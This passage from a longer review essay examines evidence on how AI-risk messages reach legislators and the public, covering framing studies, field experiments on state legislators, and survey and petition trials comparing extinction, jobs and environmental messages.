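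During these years, the share of Congress's AI messages with an ethical frame rose from almost nothing to about half, and the share with a competition frame rose from almost nothing to about a quarter. Public messages changed much less, so the public probably didn't prompt the change in Congress. Schiff notes that an "AI safety" frame became popular only after the period he studied.

### What governments said afterwards

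Studies of more recent texts cover more countries but use more varied methods, so their numbers can't be combined to show a trend. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the themes of the Senate's AI oversight hearings in 2023 and 2024, when the extinction statement was new. Even then, senators and industry witnesses often agreed that regulation should protect innovation and be distinctively American. An IBM executive asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. One witness warned against copying China's approach, so rivalry with China was used to argue about how to regulate as well as how much.

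The competition frame became stronger in Washington after the administration changed in 2025. The *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025), by the lobbying firm BGR Group, describes a shift from oversight under President Biden to deregulation and innovation, with an action plan titled *Winning the Race*. In the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), a witness at three hearings that year called the race with China "the dominant congressional concern". Both are impressions from people who work in the debate, and R Street favours light regulation, but the two accounts agree with each other and with the plan's title. Some governments also dropped "safety" from the names of AI institutes and summits.

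By 2026 computer security had become a common way to discuss the most capable models. Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* records an opening statement that moved from models that can find software flaws to the spread of Chinese models in American developer tools. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI said in September it would lobby Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI also said it would help build global standards, even if that slowed progress in capabilities. A leading company had therefore publicly accepted that standards could be worth slower progress, an argument that the competition frame usually excludes.

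Legislators elsewhere talked a lot about jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) searched about 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments and flagged 19,411 (1.3 percent) as being about AI. More than a quarter of these, 5,317, were about AI and work. Some of those speakers saw an opportunity instead of a threat, so the figure measures interest in the subject, not alarm.

National AI strategies usually give economic aims the most prominence, according to *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025), which found that 45 percent of strategies included national security. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) compared African national AI strategies by their tone, their emphasis on development and the prominence they gave to safety. These governments presented AI mainly as a way to catch up economically, and where they discussed safety, they concentrated on near-term risks.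 An advocate presenting Bourgon's statement to Nigeria's government, for example, would be addressing officials who link AI to the country's ambition of a trillion-dollar economy.

*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) counted 112 mentions of national strategic development in Chinese governance texts, 98 of technological sovereignty, 86 of "security and controllability" and 36 of privacy. (These raw counts are safer to use than the paper's percentages, which add up to 107 across its seven categories.) The mentions of "security and controllability" do not necessarily show concern about losing control of AI, because the most frequent theme in that category was state security, and a state can want to control how people use a technology without worrying that the technology will escape control.

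### Why counting words doesn't show persuasion

These studies are good evidence of which frames governments used, but not of which ones changed anybody's mind. An agency that has already decided to fund AI research may add a paragraph about China because it helps with the budget committee. A count of frames would be the same if the argument about China had persuaded the agency to fund the research.

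A common frame may also owe its success to the people who use it. Companies and defence departments have more access to government than most campaigners, and they might have succeeded with different language. To separate the effect of the message from the effect of who delivers it, a researcher has to give comparable officials different messages and see what they do.

Published documents also leave out what officials say in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an account of background talks with President Biden's senior officials, in which every conversation came back to China, whatever the officials said in public. If the account is accurate, counting the administration's public statements on oversight and safety would have underestimated how much the competition frame mattered to it.

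Even a sincere frame may have no effect on decisions. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) argues that ethical vocabulary in a national strategy is not, on its own, evidence that the people affected can influence what happens. For this reason, Schiff's comparison of problems with solutions is more informative than a total. A frame that appears next to a named agency, a budget and a deadline is closer to affecting decisions than one that appears only in a preface. Researchers could apply the same test to the US action plan of July 2025 and to the legislative framework of March 2026, in which the White House asks Congress for specific laws, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*. For advanced AI, they would need to add loss of control to the list of problems and record whether any office is responsible for it.

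## Field experiments on legislators

In a field experiment, researchers change something in people's ordinary working lives and observe what they do. For example, they might randomly assign legislators to receive either a story about AI or a fact sheet. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average in party, seniority and interest in technology, so a large difference in what they do next probably comes from the message. Only one published experiment of this kind seems to have dealt with AI, and it measured an early stage of persuasion. The experiments that measured later stages concerned veterans' benefits, college funding and a chemical ban, which are much more familiar to legislators than loss of control over AI.

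### The AI emails of 2021

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff partnered with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They reported the experiment in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). Daniel Schiff also did the studies of federal documents and congressional tweets.

The researchers wrote six emails and randomly assigned them to offices. Two told a story, one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a faulty face match and the other about the growing competition between the US and China. Two gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The two control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Within each pair, one email emphasized the economic and geopolitical side of AI and the other its social and ethical side. Every email invited the recipient to a webinar for state legislators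 that December.

Engagement was measured as clicking on a link to further material, registering for the webinar or attending it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and narratives by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff report that legislators in both parties engaged equally with the economic and ethical frames. Engagement was higher in states that had not yet passed a law on AI, and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in this last result, because the legislatures with the fewest sources of information probably need it most.

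The absolute gain depends on how many offices engaged with control emails. The study's abstract gives only the relative gains, so the table uses three assumed engagement rates for the control emails.

| Assumed control rate | Rate with expert information | Rate with a narrative | Extra offices engaged per 1,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 6 (expert), 7 (narrative) |
| 5% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 14 (expert), 17 (narrative) |
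| 10% | 12.8% | 13.4% | 28 (expert), 34 (narrative) |

If 5 percent of offices engage with emails in which a think tank describes itself, a 34 percent increase is only 1.7 percentage points. The think tank would have to send about 60 narrative emails to engage one more office than it would with the same number of emails describing itself. This could still be worth doing, since emails take little effort to send.

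The experiment found that the frames did equally well, and the same assumption lets us estimate how large a difference it could have missed. If half the offices got each frame and about 6 percent engaged overall, the margin of error on the difference between frames would be roughly plus or minus one percentage point. The ethical frame could then have drawn nearly a fifth more or less engagement than the economic one without the experiment detecting it. The comparison between narratives and expert information would be a little less precise.

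Part of the gain over the control may also have little to do with persuasion. A fact sheet or a story gives legislators something specific to open, whereas the control email offered an organisation's website, which most people have little interest in visiting.

Clicks don't reliably show a legislator's policy position, since an aide may have clicked or the legislator may have wanted arguments against regulation. The experiment also predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as Schiff (2022) reported the result in a dissertation dated that June, *Setting the Agenda for AI*. Legislators know more about AI now and may have taken sides. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describe early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and ask whether it will stay that way. Most importantly for advanced AI, Schiff and Schiff did not test a message about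 extinction. They found that an ethical frame can compete with an economic one, but the ethical example they describe concerned something that had already happened, a man's arrest by the police.

It is also unclear how far their advice to use stories applies to AI risk. Researchers at Penn State ran five randomised trials with emails to legislators about substance use, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. Some emails contained no story, some told the sender's own story and some told another person's. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* suggests that legislators may find it inauthentic when a sender tells someone else's story, and engage less as a result. A think tank that writes about Robert Williams is telling someone else's story. Nobody can give a first-hand account of human extinction, but an engineer could describe a system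 that kept going after she told it to stop.

### Briefings in person

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, measured something closer to a policy position. He spent two years in an unnamed US state legislature, working as an intern for its bipartisan Veterans Caucus, and briefed 76 members of the lower house individually on pending bills.

For each member, he randomly chose four of sixteen veterans' bills to brief them on and used the other twelve as that member's control. This produced 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 912 without. For each briefing, he gave the member a short report on the problem the bill addressed, how it would change the law and what it would cost. One report explained that military training courses counted towards a cap on university scholarships, and that exempting them would cost the state at least $200,000 a year. He told members that the caucus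 had not endorsed any of the bills.

Legislators cosponsored 8.1 percent of the bills in the control group and 13.5 percent of those he had briefed them on. After he adjusted for differences among legislators and bills, the gain was 5.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 8.4). The gain was about the same for bills that reached the floor, where presumably everyone had heard of them, as for bills that died in committee, so the briefings did more than alert members to bills they would otherwise have missed.

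One of the sixteen bills contained a drafting error, and members briefed on the bill heard about it. The sponsor corrected the error before the vote, but support was still about 17 points lower among members who had heard of it than among the others, 93 percent of whom voted for the bill. Zelizer picked this bill out afterwards and warns against reading too much into one case. But this is the only result in these experiments that concerns votes on a contested bill, and it suggests that legislators can take in criticism as well as recommendations.

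The briefings mainly influenced members who had often cosponsored the same sponsor's bills, and had little effect on those who had rarely done so. Zelizer did not randomise how sympathetic members were, so he says only that this pattern is consistent with briefings working better on sympathetic members. If the same holds for AI, a briefing is more likely to turn a sympathetic legislator into a public supporter than to convert a sceptic.

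His setting was also unusually favourable. Hardly anyone wants to oppose veterans, the legislature had no committee on veterans' affairs, and none of the 737 groups with registered lobbyists represented veterans. A member who heard about a bill from Zelizer was unlikely to hear a rival account from a company, whereas a member considering an AI bill often would.

### What colleagues pass on

Most members of this legislature shared an office suite with one or two colleagues. Zelizer used this to study cue-taking, or adopting a position because of what a colleague says or does. He repeated the experiment the following year with 81 members and 16 new bills, combined the two years' data, and looked at legislators whose officemates had received a briefing when they themselves had not.

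In this analysis, a briefing raised a member's own cosponsorship by 4.5 points and an officemate's by 3.5 points, or 79 percent as much before rounding. When both were briefed on the same bill, the gain was 11.8 points, more than the sum of the two effects, but that group included only 88 legislator-bill pairs.

The effect on officemates was 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor and 0.3 points for bills that failed in committee. Zelizer infers that legislators look to colleagues for guidance only when they have to vote. This makes sense for members with thousands of bills to consider, and it means that an advocate's briefing of one legislator may have no visible effect on colleagues until a bill is about to come up for a vote.

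The information may have spread through friendship rather than through sharing an office, since members tried to get suites with their friends. Zelizer cites a study by Rogowski and Sinclair that fits this explanation. It used the lottery for offices in the US Congress and found no consequential influence between neighbours.

He also ran an experiment in which members of a bipartisan caucus of first-term legislators discussed randomly selected bills at their meetings. Support for those bills rose, especially among members outside the sponsor's party. Members had been less willing to back a bill from the other party even when its sponsor's views were close to their own, and discussion nearly eliminated this reluctance. If AI is becoming a partisan issue, discussion among legislators from both parties could be more useful than a series of private meetings, though nobody seems to have tested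 this on an AI bill.

### When a lobbyist brings the information

Zelizer's results come from briefings by a member of the legislature's staff, but most people who warn officials about advanced AI are outside advocates. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments with lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018 and found no significant effect in any of them.

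One of these experiments took place during the second year of Zelizer's briefings and shares data with that work. A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed some legislators, while the caucus staffer gave the same information to others. Members publicly supported 16.3 percent of bills in the control group, 13.5 percent after the campaigner's briefing and 26.7 percent after the staffer's. The staffer's lead of more than 10 points over the control group arose partly because he was assigned, by chance, more of the bills that members liked anyway. When Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, the lead fell to 4 points.

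In two further experiments, a private college's lobbyist asked about 200 legislators to tweet their support for education programmes. Only some received an information sheet with the request. In the first year, the lobbyist secured support in 6 of 210 cases without the sheet and 3 of 210 with it. In the second year, the counts were 7 and 5 out of 206. In the last experiment, the president of a trade association emailed 96 legislators about student aid and did not email another 100. Nobody in either group tweeted.

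Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists. They may well be right, but the experiments are weaker evidence for this than four failures in a row would suggest. Six tweets against three are too few to show much. In the comparison with the staffer, the campaigner's results cover only 96 pairs of a legislator and a bill. A rough calculation from the raw rates suggests the campaigner's true gain could be about 4 points, as large as the staffer's adjusted gain. With only one campaigner and one staffer, the difference could also come from the two individuals. It is safer to conclude that a lobbyist's fact sheet did not have a large effect.

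Other experiments that Camp and colleagues summarise have mixed results. Grose and colleagues found that lobbying legislators' aides raised the legislators' public support for an education budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the aide to dinner instead of meeting in the capitol. Yan found that a phone call from an interest group's employee did not increase support for the group's bill, but found some evidence that calls from constituents did. These results suggest that who delivers a message, and where, can matter even when the content hardly changes. A group that warns about AI might therefore do better by giving its material to a legislature's research service, or to voters in a member's district, than by sending the member another fact sheet.

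### Donors and who turns up to the meeting

Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, studied the earlier step of getting a meeting. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign organisation, asked 191 members of the US House of Representatives to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. All the local members who would attend had given money to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three with similar voting records and districts, and picked one office in each group at random. The email to that office described the attendees as donors, while the emails to the other two described them as constituents.

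Offices that were told about donors offered meetings with more senior people than offices that were told about constituents. Of the 64 offices told about donors, 8 (12.5 percent) offered the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 3 of the 127 other offices (2.4 percent). For senior staff of any kind, the figures were 18.8 and 5.5 percent. But offices told about donors were no more likely to arrange a meeting at all. About 52 percent of them did, compared with 57 percent of the others.

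Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, and the share was the same in both groups. With so few cosponsors, the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether better access led to more support. Several of the cosponsors' offices had never answered the request for a meeting.

The donor effect may also depend on the kind of official and request. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to municipalities in five US states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). Officials are legally required to deal with such requests, whereas a congressional office can turn down a meeting for any reason.

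### Four outcomes that people confuse

When an advocate says a campaign "worked", she could mean that officials met her, paid attention, stated their support or acted. The experiments differ in which of these outcomes they measured.

| Outcome | What a researcher can count | Best randomised result |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Meetings, and the rank of the person who attends | Kalla and Broockman: senior staff at 18.8% of offices that heard about donors, 5.5% of the others |
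| Attention | Clicks, attendance, what the official remembers weeks later | Schiff and Schiff: 28% and 34% more engagement, control rate assumed above |
| Stated support | Cosponsorship, a public letter, a tweet | Zelizer: 13.5% of bills cosponsored with a briefing, 8.1% without |
| Action | Votes, amendments, money, orders to an agency | Zelizer: about 17 points fewer votes for one flawed bill |

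To tell these apart, researchers have to follow the same randomly chosen officials through all four. If a message raised attention but not cosponsorship, something would have stopped officials after they read it, which might be the proposed remedy, the party leadership or a worry about looking foolish. If it raised cosponsorship but no bill moved, the obstacle might be the committee chair, whom the message never reached. Studying only the officials who agreed to a meeting wouldn't show this, because they were probably more interested from the start.

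Cosponsoring a bill carries little political risk compared with voting against an industry in one's own district, and many legislators cosponsor bills they know will fail. In Kingdon's theory, a proposal needs a majority and an ally in office as well as interested individuals, so even a well-measured increase in stated support may not change the law.

*Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) reports a field experiment in which most state legislators showed no interest in learning what the public thought. An advocate with a poll showing that voters fear AI could therefore have trouble getting legislators to look at it.

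### The missing experiment

To test the extinction frame directly, researchers could send comparable legislators different reasons for supporting the same AI bill. US state legislators are the practical choice because there are more than 7,000 of them. Congress has 535 members and the British House of Commons has 650, which would be too few to detect small effects, and no country has enough ministers for a randomised experiment.

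The bill could require AI companies to report serious failures to a regulator. One email would only describe the bill. A second would argue for it by citing immediate harms such as fraud and failures in hospitals. A third would argue for it on the grounds that companies may build systems nobody can shut down, which could end in human extinction. The sender, length and request would stay the same. This design tests less than a whole frame in Entman's sense because the remedy is fixed. It would also be unfair to advocates who want to halt development, so they would need a separate trial with their own proposal.

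The main outcome should be whether a legislator agrees, within 60 days, to let the sender publicly name them as a supporter of the bill. Unlike cosponsorship, this means the same thing in every state. Researchers could also record clicks and meetings, and track which AI bills each legislator introduces, cosponsors and votes for over the next two sessions.

The number of legislators needed for each email is approximately

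$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares who sign after two different emails, and the $z$ terms set how strict the test is and how likely it is to detect a real difference. About 3 percent of Camp and colleagues' control cases produced a supportive tweet, so 3 percent is a reasonable guess for $p_1$. Suppose researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 5 percent. With three emails there are three comparisons to make, so they divide the usual 5 percent significance level by three, and the squared term comes to about 10.5. The formula then gives roughly 2,000 legislators per email.

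Cue-taking increases the sample needed. If officemates got different emails and talked, the difference between groups would shrink, so everyone in a suite should get the same email. But officemates probably behave alike, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated people. For suites of two with a correlation of 0.2 in their responses, researchers need 20 percent more people. They would then need about 2,400 per email, or 7,200 altogether, which is nearly every state legislator in the country. If the true rise were from 3 to 4 percent, they would need more than 25,000.

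Zelizer got around the small number of legislators by briefing each one on several bills. That wouldn't work well here, because a legislator who heard about extinction during a briefing on one AI bill would remember it when considering the next. Researchers should first run a small pilot to check the guess of 3 percent. They should also randomise separately within each state and party, so that differences between Democrats and Republicans aren't mistaken for differences between messages.

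Sending the emails in randomly ordered monthly waves would help researchers study policy windows. If an AI accident made the news halfway through, they could compare how well each message worked before and after it. They could not be sure the accident caused any change, since an election or a rival bill in the same month might also have had an effect, but they would have measurements from before anyone knew the accident would happen.

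An experiment this large could influence real laws. Zelizer's rule of thumb is that researchers should run experiments on legislators with their approval and participation, and he used only bills with support in both parties. Uncontroversial bills would be harder to find for an experiment on AI. Its emails should make only claims that the sender believes and can support, and should say that specialists disagree about the risk of extinction. That might weaken the message, but an advocate will have to admit the disagreement anyway once a legislator asks.

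## Message experiments on the public

A legislator's staff spend much of their time on what constituents bring to them, so a campaigner who can't get a meeting may try to reach constituents instead. Schiff's study of tweets and Yan's experiment with phone calls give some reason to think that legislators respond to the public. But opinions that voters never mention are easy to overlook, and Kalla's experiment suggests that few legislators look for them.

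Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens to it. They want voters to raise AI as an issue themselves. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which does research and communication on AI risk, and the others work for a campaign agency and a think tank, so they are studying a strategy they also support.

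A message can make people more worried about AI, more willing to do something about it, or more supportive of a particular rule. These outcomes often don't occur together. A bookkeeper who worries that AI will take her job may decide to retrain but never write to anyone about it. Someone who tells a pollster that he favours strict regulation may still vote based on petrol prices.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

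Some critics think that talk of extinction makes people care less about harms that AI already causes. A *Nature* editorial urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how to assess extreme risks, quotes the editorial and disputes it. If these critics are right, someone who has just read that AI could end humanity will worry less about a biased hiring program than before.

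Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. In three preregistered online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophic risks but did not lower concern about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risks.

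The experiments were large and randomised, so they are good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. However, reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from years of news coverage. Hoes worded the finding carefully in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

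The result also doesn't show what happens inside a government. Someone answering a survey can be very worried about both extinction and bias, but a committee with ten days for hearings can't give all ten to each. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as humanlike, makes this distinction. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, and concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would need to compare budgets and hearing schedules from before and after a government took up catastrophic risk.

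An advocate who mentions extinction therefore probably won't make voters indifferent to deepfakes. But we can learn little from Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about whether mentioning extinction will make voters do anything.

### The Social Change Lab trial

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI. It measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, describes the results and argues that campaigners should start with harms closer to people's lives. On an index of mobilisation, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, relationship harms 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The trial also recorded behaviour, and by the end more than a quarter of the participants had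 signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The gap between 100 and 14 looks enormous, but its meaning depends on how Social Change Lab built the index, which the post doesn't explain. Researchers often rescale a measure so that the best message scores 100 and the worst scores 0:

$$s_i = 100 \times \frac{x_i - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Here $x_i$ could be the share of people who signed the petition after reading message $i$. Suppose 40 percent signed after reading the message about the environment, 25 percent after the one about job loss and 10 percent after the one about extinction. The scores would be 100, 50 and 0. If the shares were 27, 26 and 25 percent, the scores would be the same, although a campaigner would hardly notice the difference between the messages.

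Rescaling a single measure from 0 to 100 across the harms would have put extinction, which came last, at 0. It scored 14, so Social Change Lab probably used a more complicated method. It may have averaged several measures, with extinction near the bottom on most of them. Or it may have set a control group at 0 and the best message, on environmental harm, at 100, in which case reading about extinction had about a seventh of the effect of reading about environmental harm. The absolute effects could still be large or small, such as gains of 2 and 14 percentage points, or of 0.2 and 1.4.

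Chance also affects the scores. Social Change Lab planned to divide participants among eight conditions, according to its request for donations on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the trial kept to this plan, each group had about 430 people. With roughly a quarter of each group signing the petition, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 6 percentage points. If the underlying differences between the middle scores were smaller than that, their order could easily change in a second trial.

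The wording of the texts is another possible explanation. If people read only one text about each harm, a vivid account of a drained river might do better than a dull account of extinction because it was better written. Social Change Lab's founder worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and the Climate Emergency Fund recently donated to the lab. People with this background may find it easier to write well about environmental harms, though that's no reason to think anyone biased the trial.

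According to the post, people were more likely to act when a harm was happening now and when they were concerned for others, especially those they felt responsible for. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but it may not have caused it, because researchers can randomly assign a text but not the anger that follows. People who were already angry at technology companies may have been angrier after reading and readier to sign. Still, the finding fits the scores fairly well. A resident who learns that a data centre will raise her water bill knows whom to be angry with and which council meeting to attend, but it's harder to say what she should do this week about a future system that nobody can shut down.

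The harms that most concern people may also differ from those that move them to act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a London protest against AI, mentions Social Change Lab research which found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but that environmental harm topped the index for mobilisation. A campaigner who chose her message from a poll about threats could therefore alarm people without moving them to act.

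According to the forum post, events outside the survey match the trial's results. The post compares the London protest, which drew about 300 people in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a proposed data centre. I think this comparison is weak, because signing a petition takes far less time than marching, and a town has the power to refuse a building permit, whereas a protest in London can't halt AI development worldwide.

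The London protest also didn't test the extinction message on its own. According to Transformer, PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, organised the march with a new group called Pull the Plug, and the marchers talked about water use, illustration and corporate power as well as human survival. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen people. Turnout may have grown because of the wider range of complaints, but the new co-organiser and eight more months of AI news are equally plausible causes.

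### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers to explain why warnings of extinction have not produced a mass movement. The first is that people avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defensive, so they cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, even when they know about this bias, so a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves within months feels unrealistic. The third is that people remember information better when they can connect it with themselves (the self-reference effect), and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

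*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is a counterexample from the Cold War, since it affected public opinion even though it dealt with mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was within viewers' experience, because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of other cities. This reply is reasonable, but it means the third barrier could weaken as people meet more AI systems that ignore instructions. It also suggests that reminders of death are not enough to make a message fail.

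*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed a Harvard audience before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation about existential risk from AI. The median probability they gave to existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. The change was larger among those who had known less about the subject. Afterwards, 96 percent of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The respondents had chosen to attend and had started with a median estimate of 50 percent, and there was no comparison group. Still, the result makes it hard to believe Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that most people may be incapable of engaging with the idea. Whether people engage might depend more on having time and a chance to hear objections than on the topic.

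Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the three barriers operate in messages about AI. Researchers could look for evidence by testing versions of a warning about loss of control that differ only in whether they mention death, rely on rapid self-improvement, or are set in a familiar place such as the reader's own hospital. If removing the mention of death made no difference, the first barrier would look doubtful.

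### Choosing between eighteen messages

For their own test, in October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans on eighteen messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each of the fifteen questions showed four messages chosen at random, and respondents picked the most and least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose when they might otherwise rate everything highly.

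Jobs came first on average, and children's safety also did well, with the most consistent scores across its three messages. Existential risk came last and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which could be useful to know when approaching a legislator whose voters come mostly from either group.

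A forced choice shows which message people prefer, but not how many would act. For example, a message about jobs might persuade 31 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction might persuade 30, but the extinction message would lose almost every comparison if nearly everyone found the jobs message slightly more compelling. Everyone in the test saw messages, so it also can't show whether any of the eighteen would change what people do.

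Because each theme had only three messages, one bad sentence can also lower a whole theme's score. In the mental health theme, a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real did much worse than the other two. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero, meaning people chose the other two messages as best and worst almost equally often.

People may also be wrong about what would motivate them. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run with Extinction Rebellion, on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, Shreedhar says that people had said they would prefer gentle, polite messages about the climate, but urgent ones worked better. A ranking of AI messages based on stated preference alone therefore deserves limited trust. Social Change Lab's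 trial is stronger on this point because it included a real petition, and the extinction message also came last in it.

Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that extinction is a poor opening message for mobilising the general public in Britain and the United States. They are much weaker evidence about which message is best. Jobs did best in the American test, which had no environmental theme, but came well behind the environment in the British trial. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups may partly explain this. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

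### Did concern about loss of control fall?

The forum post also claims that the extinction message is becoming less effective. It cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, which it says found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years.

Showing a fall over two years requires two surveys, but Trippenbach and colleagues describe only one in their post. Seismic carried it out in June 2025 with about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They don't say where the earlier figure came from, or whether the question and the countries were the same. A difference in wording alone could produce a gap of this size, because far more people will say yes when asked whether loss of control concerns them than will pick it from a list as one of their main worries.

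Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, instead write that concern about loss of control is holding steady at around 60 percent in various polls, and they cite Seismic's own report as one of the sources. Without two surveys that use the same question and similar samples, advocates shouldn't use the drop from 67 to 36 percent as evidence that warnings have backfired. The steady 60 percent is also approximate and drawn from several polls, and it isn't evidence that three years of warnings have raised concern.

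### Agreement without urgency

Polls about AI rules usually find large majorities in favour. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 1,004 likely American voters in February 2026 and reported the results in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). More than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI systems and wanted companies held accountable for harms. Respondents chose between opposing statements, so the results depend heavily on how attractive the alternative was. In October 2025, according to the forum post, Gallup found that 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

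This kind of agreement puts little pressure on legislators. When Seismic asked people in its five countries to rank AI against other problems, they put it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A legislator who ignores a rule that 80 percent of voters support may lose nothing if almost none of them choose a candidate because of it. This would explain why advocates can cite large majorities year after year while bills make little progress.

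Seismic's ranking is from June 2025, and AI may have moved up since then, at least where it is a local issue. According to the forum post, more than 800 community groups in 49 states are organising against data centres, and the number of groups more than doubled in the first three months of 2026. The post also cites a May Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre near their community. These groups are pressing officials about AI infrastructure, and may or may not go on to press for controls on the most capable models.

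Some of the concern about AI may be about who benefits from it. In Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, a study of British opinion based on a survey and focus groups, a former teacher in Lancashire said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in Seismic's data, where women and people on lower incomes worried more about AI's negative effects. The researchers think people see AI as part of an economy that already treats them badly. If so, a campaigner could reach more people by talking about power and fairness than by talking about AI as a separate subject, although inequality did poorly in the researchers' own message test.

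In a preregistered online experiment, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found that negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulating AI. The messenger made little difference, but in the experiments on legislators the messenger sometimes seemed to matter, perhaps because legislators know the lobbyists and have to deal with them again.

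### What the public would be asking for

Environmental messages therefore did well on both willingness to act and support for regulation. Their drawback for someone worried about loss of control is that people angry about AI's use of water and electricity will tend to ask for limits on that use. A government could grant those limits without testing any models for dangerous behaviour.

Trippenbach and colleagues expect some rules made in response to one AI harm to be useful against others. For example, after a chatbot contributes to a child's death, a government might require safety testing before release and independent audits, make developers liable, and protect whistleblowers. Officials could later use the same powers and inspectors against catastrophic risks. Environmental policy grew in roughly this way, as separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy came together under one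 heading.

They accept that this may not happen. A campaign about chatbots could end with age limits and parental controls, after which politicians move on. It could also lead companies to portray the whole subject as a moral panic. The environmental comparison shows only that such a merger is possible. Whether the strategy works depends on what the first law contains, so campaigners who start with children or jobs would need to draft the broader measures before the public gets angry.

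Search data suggest that a proximate harm can draw public interest to AI regulation. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023 and barely moved during the British government's AI summit that November. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues call these data illustrative, and people who search for a phrase may not go on to call a legislator. But the timing fits Birkland's account of focusing events.

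### From the public to a private meeting

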